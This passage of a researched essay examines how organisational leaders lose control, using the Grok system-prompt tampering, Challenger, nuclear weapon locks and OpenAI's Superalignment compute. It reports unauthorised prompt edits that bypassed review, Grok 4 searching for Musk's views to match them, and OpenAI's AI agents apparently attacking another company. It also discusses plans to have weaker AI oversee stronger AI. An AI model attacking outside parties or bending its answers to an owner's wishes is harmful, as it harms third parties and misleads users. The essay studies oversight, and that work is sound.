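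Colleagues can also help leaders by discouraging one another from shirking. *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* reports that most workers believe they can easily tell when a colleague is shirking. They were most likely to act where employees had a share in profits or ownership and also took part in decisions or worked in teams. AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so their employees may keep one another at work too. But employees who own shares gain from whatever raises the company's value, so they may be less eager to report that a colleague has skipped a slow safety test.

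A chief executive can dismiss AI researchers more easily than the head of a public agency can dismiss police officers or social workers. But the researchers' work is at least as hard to supervise, since only another expert can tell whether someone who had no results this week was idle or unlucky. If the findings of Brehm and Gates carry over to AI researchers, an order to build a better model needs little supervision, because most of the staff joined the company to do that. Their enthusiasm would not help a leader who ordered them to stop building it. The fact that a company gets its researchers to work hard is therefore weak evidence that they would stop when told to.

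### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice said that someone had changed its chatbot's instructions without permission. The chatbot, Grok, answers questions on X, the social network Musk also controls. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, a text the company places before each conversation to direct how the model behaves. Anyone who can edit this text can change what Grok tells a very large number of people, without managers having to pass the instruction down.

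In February, users of X read Grok's prompt, which xAI had left open to them, and noticed a line telling Grok to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation given by Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he said the company's code reviewers had missed it.

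The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering the answers by other means, such as further training. That is possible, but updates to a model can also change its answers in ways nobody planned.

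The second change, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, was to the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the murder of white farmers, when people asked it about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck tried it with a photograph from a dog show and got an answer on the same subject. The replies were nearly identical, so she concluded that somebody had written the answer in and had mistakenly made it appear far too often. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

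xAI explained itself nearly two days after the change. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that somebody had got round the review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could examine every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers day and night.

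In both cases, the claim that somebody acted without the leaders' approval comes from xAI itself. VentureBeat noted that in May the company gave no names or technical details. Reilly wrote in *A 'Rogue Employee' Was Behind Grok's Unprompted 'White Genocide' Mentions* that the company had blamed a rogue employee, but the parts of its statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* do not say who made the change. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had shared a post about murdered white farmers the day before, but acknowledged having no proof. It also thought that employees might have seen Grok contradict Musk on the subject and tried to make it agree with him more. Krasner's warning that leaders may find it convenient to seem ineffectual applies here, since a company has an interest in blaming one person for a change that benefits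 its owner.

Even if xAI's account is true, it does not describe staff resisting their leader, since the February change protected Musk from criticism and the May change made Grok repeat a theme of his own posts. Babuschkin said the employee who made the February change had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help. An employee who guesses at the owner's wishes can embarrass the company as badly as one who opposes him, and may be harder to stop because colleagues can easily assume the owner approved.

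The two episodes also show a drawback of a short chain. Managers and reviewers dilute good orders, but they can also stop bad ones. The review missed the bad change in February, and somebody bypassed it in May. xAI reversed both changes quickly, but only after people outside the company drew attention to them.

xAI's promise of openness was also an order that someone had to carry out. The company created a public collection of Grok's prompts. When Grok began posting antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts into the collection by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new version automatically.

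Changes that xAI did approve also had mixed results. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. It found that xAI had repeatedly altered the public version to favour conservative views, often after Musk complained. By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, according to the analysis that FlowingData (2025) quotes. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk's staff evidently acted quickly on his complaints, but some control was also lost at the last step, between the instructions and the model. That July, as Willison recorded, xAI found another side effect: when users asked the new Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to match the company's view. xAI added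 a line to the prompt telling it to rely on its own analysis.

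## How leaders lose sight of what their organisation is doing

Leaders can correct an order that changed on its way down only if they find out about the change. Suppose the engineer tells the team leader about leaving out four tests of a new model's hacking ability that crashed. The team leader writes that testing is finished apart from some technical problems, and the manager passes this on without mentioning the problems. The director tells the head of research that the safety team has no objections, and the chief executive hears that the model is safe. Nobody intends to mislead, but each person keeps the report brief, as a busy superior would want.

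Some of this loss is unavoidable. If 3,125 people each write a one-page report, and each manager above them condenses five pages into one, the chief executive gets five pages. Her subordinates choose what goes into those pages, which gives them a share in her decisions.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out how large that share can be. In their terms, formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a leader can choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and at least one would do serious harm, so nobody wants to pick at random. The leader has probability *E* of learning what every project would bring, and her subordinate has probability *e*.

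If the leader is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it, because she expects it to be better than nothing and cannot tell which project would be better still. The subordinate therefore decides in practice with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

With *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8, the subordinate really decides in (1 − 0.2) × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of cases. The leader really decides in 20 per cent, and in the other 16 per cent neither knows enough and nothing happens. Yet she signs off every project that goes ahead. How often she overrules him is not a reliable guide to who really decides either, because he may never propose what he expects her to refuse.

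A leader may have good reasons to accept this. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 75 to her on average. She can then expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.64 × 75 = 68. If she rejected everything she had not studied herself, she could expect only 20. If she studied more and raised *E* to 0.5 while the subordinate worked as hard as before, she could expect 80. But half of his work would now make no difference, so he would probably do less of it. If *e* also fell to 0.5, she could expect 68.75, which is less than one point more than she started with, and she would have spent much more time studying.

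Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its leaders have more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. A leader who only promised not to interfere would break the promise whenever she knew better. If she is plainly too busy to interfere, her subordinates can count on often getting their way, so they look harder for good projects. Urgency also reduces checking, because a firm gains less by delaying a product for a closer look if the product will soon be out of date. An AI company's leaders are therefore likely to approve more on trust when they expect a rival to release something next month.

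The subordinate may also prefer to keep her ignorant. Suppose he has early notes that would make the projects easier for her to study, and that her favourite project would give him a fraction β of what he would get from his own favourite. In the model, he gains from sharing the notes only if β is greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.8, he withholds them even when her choice would give him three quarters of what his own would. So a well-informed subordinate whose aims differ somewhat from his leader's has the most to lose by briefing her.

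The case for approving proposals on trust depends on the assumption that the subordinate's favourite project is no worse than doing nothing. If each proposal also carried a 1 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to the leader, its average value to her would drop from 75 to about −26, and she should refuse any proposal she had not checked. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed leader can still use her formal authority in such a case by withholding approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful projects. This works only if she can verify the evidence.

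The model is also limited to decisions where someone has to find out what is worth doing. When a leader already knows what she wants, such as to take chips away from a training run, closer supervision should produce more obedience.

### How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person either knows the facts or knows that they don't. The model therefore leaves out cases like that of the space shuttle's rocket boosters, where the engineers and managers responsible had studied a fault for years and wrongly believed they understood it.

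On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case because it looked like a clear example of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that she changed her mind in the archives, when she realised that the official investigators had not understood the language NASA's managers used.

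In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of her research for forest firefighters, Vaughan (1997) traces how the engineers came to accept the damage. They had expected the O-rings to come back from a flight undamaged. When one came back damaged, they analysed it, concluded that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan considers this the critical decision because it set the precedent for the next. Over the following years the same group accepted more and more damage in steps that each looked small and sensible, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

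Problems were normal at NASA because the shuttle was a new design that had to fly repeatedly, and everyone knew it would come back needing repairs. NASA had a written procedure for judging the risks that remained, and its documents were full of phrases such as "acceptable erosion". Bad news about the O-rings also tended to come with reassurance. Engineers would find a cause for the damage, in one case a piece of lint, and correct it, and several flights would go well. In January 1985, a launch after three nights of around 20°F (−7°C) produced the worst damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, and did not expect such weather again. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight, but this reassured the engineers further because they had started positioning the rings in a way that made erosion more likely, and had predicted the result.

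NASA had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would largely pay for the programme. After the fourth flight, its leaders declared the shuttle operational, which made it very hard to stop for more tests. Engineers needed numbers to justify delaying a launch, and a bad feeling about a seal was not enough. According to Vaughan, the Thiokol engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had recommended the earlier flights.

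### The night before the launch

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that a colleague rang to say the temperature might drop to 18°F (−8°C) by morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah arranged a telephone conference for 8.15 that evening. They chose the time themselves so that NASA could decide before fuelling and avoid the expense of draining the tank, but this left them little time to prepare. They divided up the charts and did not look them over together, and some of them wrote the final recommendation without seeing the data.

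Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But its charts also included data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30°F, and a record of seal trouble at 75°F. Some of the charts came from presentations in which Thiokol had argued for launching. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, who oversaw the boosters, angrily attacked the analysis. They would have had to defend it to their own superiors, and a fixed limit of 53°F would have complicated every later launch.

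Thiokol asked for a private break. In Utah, a senior manager who knew little about the technology took charge and repeated Marshall's objections. The engineers had no new data to answer them with, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Thiokol said it now favoured launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

Thirty-four people at three sites took part in the teleconference, and they could not see participants at the other sites. During the break, people in Alabama and Florida expected a cancellation, and Marshall's most senior participant was already listing whom to call to stop the launch. The engineers in Utah did not know this. Vaughan writes that people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. McDonald, however, told the official inquiry that he had kept arguing with NASA's managers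 in Florida after the break and had refused to sign the recommendation. Still, nobody put together the doubts of the three groups, and the shuttle took off the next morning at 36°F (2°C).

### Rule-breaking or rule-following

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the former secretary of state William Rogers, put much more weight on managers' failings. In its report of June 1986, it criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them, and Thiokol's managers for overriding their engineers to satisfy a major customer. It found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know the recent history of the O-rings or Thiokol's original advice, and probably wouldn't have launched if they had. In an appendix, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly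 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

Vaughan disputes the impression that NASA's managers deliberately did wrong in launching Challenger. She found that they had followed every rule NASA had for launch decisions. Some engineers had favoured the launch, but only those opposed to it had testified. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. If the managers had believed that they were risking seven lives for the schedule, they could have waited a few hours for a second launch opportunity that afternoon, when the forecast was between 40 and 50°F.

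The afternoon slot is good evidence that the managers did not think the launch was unsafe, but weaker evidence that they had listened properly. To protect the crew, NASA demanded quantitative proof before it would launch, but that night the managers demanded the same kind of proof from people who wanted to wait. Vaughan herself thinks, in hindsight, that engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop a launch.

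The two accounts are more compatible than they look. The commission showed that information about the O-rings had not reached top managers, and Vaughan explained why the people who had it did not think it worth passing on. A rule that people must report serious problems to their superiors achieves little if they have already classed the problem as acceptable. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book by an American health agency, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to be secretive. An AI company that limits what each team knows in order to protect security takes a similar risk.

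After the *Challenger* accident in 1986, NASA redesigned the joint that had failed, replaced managers and tightened its rules. Vaughan objected that this left alone the senior officials who had promised Congress more launches than the agency could afford. In February 2003 a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its return to Earth, after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing at launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk. The programme's manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing while the crew were in orbit, and managers refused.

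NASA had different managers by then, which counts against blaming *Challenger* on a few bad ones, though individuals may still have been to blame both times. But in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that punishment is meant to deter people who weigh what they might gain and risk by doing wrong. It does little to deter a manager who sees no danger, and it could make colleagues slower to report the next problem.

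NASA's leaders spoke of safety, but its staff inferred from the budgets and the timetable that the schedule came first, and in putting it first they followed their leaders closely.

### High reliability and normal accidents

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied three of them: an air traffic control system, a nuclear power plant and the crews of aircraft carriers. A carrier lands jets on a short moving deck, and most of its crew are barely out of school. It has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, gives way to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a very junior sailor can stop a landing.

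*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (Arnold, 2022) summarises the principles that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew from high-reliability organisations in *Managing the Unexpected*. Members of these organisations look constantly for failures, distrust simple explanations, and pay attention to what is happening now. They prepare to recover from surprises, and they defer to expertise over rank. They treat a near miss as evidence that something is wrong, whereas NASA's engineers were reassured each time a shuttle came back with eroded seals.

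The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but operators took an indicator light to mean it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed.

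Perrow also distrusted backups because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risk. If two seals each fail once in 100 flights and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10,000. But if the only cause of failure is cold that stiffens both at once, both will fail once in 100. He thought training could not remove the danger either, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. In a complex system, people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening, while a tightly coupled system needs them to obey a central plan instantly. The research on carriers suggests that a crew can learn to switch between the two, at least in work it has practised thousands of times.

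In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because everyone involved knew how bad an accident could be, there was plenty of money, and the armed forces could train and discipline their staff far more strictly than most employers. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the records.

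One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the take-off signal instead, and pilots who believed that war had begun ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

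In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a bomber in the area to watch the station, so that if commanders lost contact with the station, they could tell a technical fault from an attack. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, and might well have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked. The precaution had created a new way for leaders to be misinformed.

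Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that the commands learned less from near-accidents than the high-reliability research would suggest, because officers had reasons to hide or play down failures that their superiors might blame them for. La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations work, and had never claimed that good organisation makes accidents impossible.

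Near-accidents are hard to interpret as evidence of safety, because something went wrong and somebody stopped it. What they show depends largely on whether a designed safeguard or luck prevented the accident, and an officer with a car was not much of a designed safeguard. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 40 per cent chance of going 45 years without one. Leaders whose organisation has never had an accident may therefore know very little about how safe it is.

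### Aligning AI step by step

Many plans for safe AI assume a highly reliable organisation without describing how to build one. Arnold (2023), who works on the online forum LessWrong, examines a plan of this kind in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*. He had heard it from a safety researcher and recognised it in OpenAI's proposals. Under the plan, a company builds a fairly weak AI and uses it to find ways of aligning a stronger one, or making it act as people intend. The company then uses the stronger AI to prepare for the next, and monitors each one closely. Arnold adds that the company must be ready at every stage to pause indefinitely if the next AI would be too dangerous, a step he says the plan's supporters usually leave unstated.

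Arnold asks whether an organisation could carry out the plan, leaving aside whether the techniques would work. Employees who do not believe in the danger will get round the precautions or follow them only for show. Noticing when to stop is hard, especially when it means giving up a major project. OpenAI learned only afterwards, in July 2026, that its own AI agents had probably attacked another company. A pause also leaves managers with idle staff, who may go on making the AI more capable if they are told to find something to do. Staff who fear for their jobs will resist a pause, and those who disagree with it can take their knowledge to a competitor. Arnold concludes that everyone with power in the company, including its leading engineers, must consider it "one of their primary jobs to be ready to stop".

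Arnold uses hospitals as evidence of how long it takes to create such a culture. He cites a report from Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa, on an effort to apply the high-reliability principles. The rate of serious safety events, defined as departures from the standard of care that do a patient more than minor temporary harm, fell to zero over nine years according to his earlier notes, or eight according to his later essay. Arnold reasons that if hospital staff, who get quick feedback and badly want to avoid killing patients, needed eight years, AI companies should start now.

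In the essay he is unsure whether to believe the hospitals' claims, and in a later review of his notes he assumes that the graph is "exaggerated and confused", though he still thinks it suggests a minimum time for such a change. The way Genesis collected the figures is another reason to doubt them. It counted an event only if somebody reported it and a specialist then asked for an investigation, and doctors had no formal training in reporting. If 20 patients were seriously harmed every year, but the share that staff reported fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the number of recorded events would fall from 16 to 4. Even if the figures are right, one group of hospitals cannot show the shortest time in which any organisation could change.

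Arnold thinks laboratories working on dangerous viruses are a better comparison, but his evidence is a conversation with one former employee, who said that staff took as few precautions as they could get away with and that leaders tried to have their laboratories placed in the least demanding safety category. One reader of the essay added a similar second-hand account, from his wife's work with the Covid virus in a high-security laboratory. Staff there had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, yet some put off replacing filters and batteries in their protective suits.

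Other readers questioned Arnold's proposal that a culture of safety be among a company's top three priorities. One replied that anything below first place tends to lose when priorities conflict, and another argued that companies rarely develop such a culture unless regulators force them to. A third suggested that chip design and self-driving cars may be closer to AI development than aircraft carriers are, because their developers also build new things in stages and can lose billions if they leave too many faults in. These developers often have a separate team for finding faults, sometimes larger than the design team, and the chief executive reviews its evidence before a release. This gives leaders information that does not depend on the people who want the project to go ahead.

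One critic of trying to fix this through culture proposed having an AI check every job researchers submit to the computing cluster and reject dangerous ones. That could catch a team that ignores a pause, but somebody would still have to tell the AI what counts as dangerous, and at NASA the engineers' own definition changed with each flight.

Dickens (2025), in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, rejects the plan of having AI solve the alignment problem. He argues that companies with this plan are admitting that they do not expect to solve the problem themselves, and are relying on a method nobody has tried. If he is right, even a perfectly run company would fail unless it was willing to stop. Arnold's case for being ready to stop holds whether or not Dickens is right, and Arnold's hospital figures do little to strengthen or weaken it. Better evidence would come from rehearsals in which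 a company orders a pause without warning and records how long its teams take to stop, which work continues, and how much of this its leaders hear about.

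## How departments pursue their own goals

Even when leaders receive accurate reports, their departments may pursue different goals. Nobody can work directly on a goal as broad as "build AI that benefits everyone", so leaders divide it up. One department gets a launch date, and another gets the job of finding dangerous behaviour. Each hires people who are good at its part of the work and promotes those who do it best. After a few years, its staff may sincerely believe that their part is the organisation's main purpose.

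### Coalitions, allies and budgets

Cyert and March, on whose work Allison drew, argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that people have goals but organisations, strictly speaking, do not. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, customers and others who each want something from it. These members bargain over terms, which include both money and promises about policy. An AI company might promise a star researcher that it will keep publishing its research findings, and promise a large customer that it will keep those findings secret.

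The bargaining does not produce a consistent set of goals. Cyert and March called the outcome a quasi-resolution of conflict, because the members carry on together without settling their disagreements. Each department solves its own problems, and the firm requires only that each goal be met to an acceptable level. Leaders also attend to conflicting goals one at a time. For example, a factory manager wants long, steady production runs, while a sales manager wants the factory to make whatever customers have just ordered. If the firm favours sales one month and the factory the next, nobody has to choose between the two demands.

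When leaders attend to goals one at a time, they give more attention to those whose failures are easy to see. Suppose an AI company's leaders deal each quarter with whatever has visibly gone wrong. If release dates slip in twelve quarters over five years, and a safety failure comes to light in one, the leaders will have dealt with release dates twelve times and safety once, even if they consider safety more important.

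Departments also pick up goals from outside allies. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the American government created in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor region. The TVA ran its farming programme through the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to avert a threat from them. The alliance helped protect the TVA's electricity business from political attack. In return, the TVA's own agricultural department came to promote the colleges' interests. It opposed federal agencies that worked with poorer farmers, and it helped to end a policy of keeping wide strips of land around the reservoirs publicly owned.

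The TVA departed from its original goals with the consent of at least one of its leaders. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and favoured the colleges from the start.

Budgets record who won such contests, as Aaron Wildavsky observed in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster, he later showed that simple rules described the budgets of most American federal agencies quite well. Under these rules, an agency asks for a steady multiple of what it got last year, and Congress grants a steady fraction of the request. For example, an agency that always asks for 10 per cent more and gets 95 per cent of its request will grow by 4.5 per cent a year. An agency that asks for the same percentage increase but gets only 90 per cent of its request will shrink by 1 per cent a year. If they start out equal,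 the first will be about 70 per cent larger after ten years, although nobody decided that it should be.

A department's standing inside the organisation also affects its share of resources. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik (1974) found that the more powerful departments at the University of Illinois got more money than their teaching load could explain. Departments in an AI company compete for chips in a similar way.

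### The Polaris missile

A department with its own goals and methods can serve its leaders very well. The US Navy set up the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn in 1955 to develop a sea-based ballistic missile. Submarines began to patrol with the Polaris missile in November 1960, years ahead of the original plan, and many people credited the office's management methods. In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky gave much more credit to the office's political skill.

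The most celebrated of these methods was PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners draw a project as a network of tasks, and estimate an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b* for each. The expected time is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6,

so a task that will probably take 6 weeks, but could take as few as 4 or as many as 14, has an expected time of 7. The longest chain of tasks through the network gives the expected length of the project. This is too hopeful wherever chains meet. If a task can start only when two others are finished, and each of those independently has an even chance of being finished by Friday, it can start on Monday only one time in four.

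Sapolsky found that PERT did little to get Polaris built. Many of the technical staff distrusted it and managed their work in other ways. It was more useful for keeping outsiders from interfering. Officials from the Pentagon, Congress and the rest of the Navy might have demanded changes, but they saw computers and a room full of coloured charts and concluded that the office had things under control. Sapolsky remarked that it made no difference whether parts of the system worked, or even existed, so long as the right people believed in it.

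The office had other political strategies. It presented Polaris as unlike anything the Air Force had, because an enemy could not find the submarines to destroy them. It involved scientists who might otherwise have become critics in the project, as the TVA had done with the colleges, and gave up some immediate gains to keep its supporters.

Many admirals feared that the missile would take money from ships, but the head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, strongly supported it, and so did the White House. The office therefore fended off the officials between it and these leaders so that it could do what the leaders wanted. This worked well because the office and the leaders agreed. If the missile had been failing, the same charts could have reassured Burke too.

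### The Navy and the blockade of Cuba

Allison's best-known example of weak control is the blockade of October 1962, when the United States was pressing the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. In his account, President Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line of ships closer to the island to give Soviet leaders more time to think. The Navy preferred a line beyond the range of aircraft based in Cuba, and Allison inferred from the positions of ships that the Navy had not moved the line as ordered.

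He also retold a quarrel in the Navy's operations room. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, demanded to know what would happen if a Soviet ship refused to stop. In this version, Admiral George Anderson, who had succeeded Burke, waved a book of regulations at him and told him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

Dan Caldwell (1978) and Joseph Bouchard (1991), among others, later studied the Navy's records and concluded that the Navy had not defied the president over the line. The quarrel probably took place in some form, though Anderson remembered it as milder. Krasner relied on Allison for his view that Kennedy had exceptional difficulty controlling the operation, so these corrections weaken that view too.

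The Navy's hunt for Soviet submarines followed a plan that American leaders had discussed, although some writers have also treated it as a case of officers acting on their own. In a recording of a White House meeting on 24 October, McNamara explains to the president that ships would drop practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington sent Moscow a description of the signal, but it apparently never reached the submarines. According to one crew member, the captain of a submarine under these charges thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo. Other veterans dispute this. Because the American sailors were carrying out their leaders' plan, perfect obedience would have made the encounter no safer.

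In his research on nuclear near-accidents, Sagan found better examples of poor control during the same crisis, several of which resulted from routine procedures. On 26 October the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a base in California, while other missiles there stood ready for war.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, came closer to defiance. In 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. Engineers developed coded locks, later known as permissive action links, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for the weapons assigned to NATO.

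In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver describes a conflict between "always" and "never". Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise, but many measures that help with one make the other harder. Officers at Strategic Air Command worried more about "always", fearing that a lock could fail or an attack could kill the people who had the codes. They also had more reason to notice such problems, because they could see a lock delay a crew during an exercise, whereas an unauthorised launch had never happened.

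Historians agree that SAC's commanders disliked the locks and that SAC's own weapons got them later than those in Europe. The Navy's submarine missiles went without a comparable lock until the 1990s. Accounts differ on SAC's Minuteman missiles, which McNamara believed were protected by locks. Bruce Blair, who had served in a Minuteman launch crew in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set the code to eight zeros and kept it that way until 1977. He said the crews followed a checklist that included making sure the dials showed only zeros. McNamara was outraged when Blair told him. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

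If Blair was right, SAC installed the locks and then made them useless, and an inspector who counted them would have reported full compliance. Even then, a single officer could not have fired a missile, because a launch required several people to act together. If the Air Force was right, the case shows only that a department argued against a safeguard and got it later than others did, with its leaders' knowledge.

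### Computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got anything close to 20 per cent, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and the team's share was always far below the promised amount. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely turned this team down. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. OODA Loop carried a similar account from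 a member of the team, who may have been one of Kahn's sources.

The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to work on superintelligence alignment, and it expected many teams to contribute to that work, so it could have counted what other teams used. The pledge also covered only chips secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and just over 1 per cent after four.

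Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in refusing the team's requests. So the people who withheld the chips were senior managers with the authority to do so, which is hardly a case of a department disobeying the company's leaders. It is unclear what Sam Altman, the chief executive, knew about each refusal. Leike blamed the leaders, writing that he had disagreed with them about the company's core priorities "for quite some time".

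The team's influence within the company may also have affected its access to chips. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team then found it harder to get chips, and sources said it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, had been unable to secure the chips that the company had publicly promised the team.

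After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Fortune (2024) cited a report that their work would become part of the company's broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended an approach based on rigorous testing and close feedback from each new model. They may have concluded that this kind of safety work was more useful than research on AI that did not yet exist. Several safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake from the start, because it could set safety staff and other researchers against each other.

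### Staff whose job is responsible AI

Studies of other technology companies suggest how work can lose out even when leaders publicly support it and no one forbids it. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews with people in Silicon Valley whose job was to deal with ethical problems. These "ethics owners" had to work within beliefs already common in their companies, including that talented engineers can judge ethical matters themselves and that most problems have a technical solution. They could produce checklists and tools, which fitted those beliefs, but arguing against a product that would sell was much harder.

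Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). The interviewees said companies commonly acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. People often did the work on top of their official jobs, and the usual performance measures gave them little credit for it. The interviewees hoped for reviews early in a project and for the authority to stop a product.

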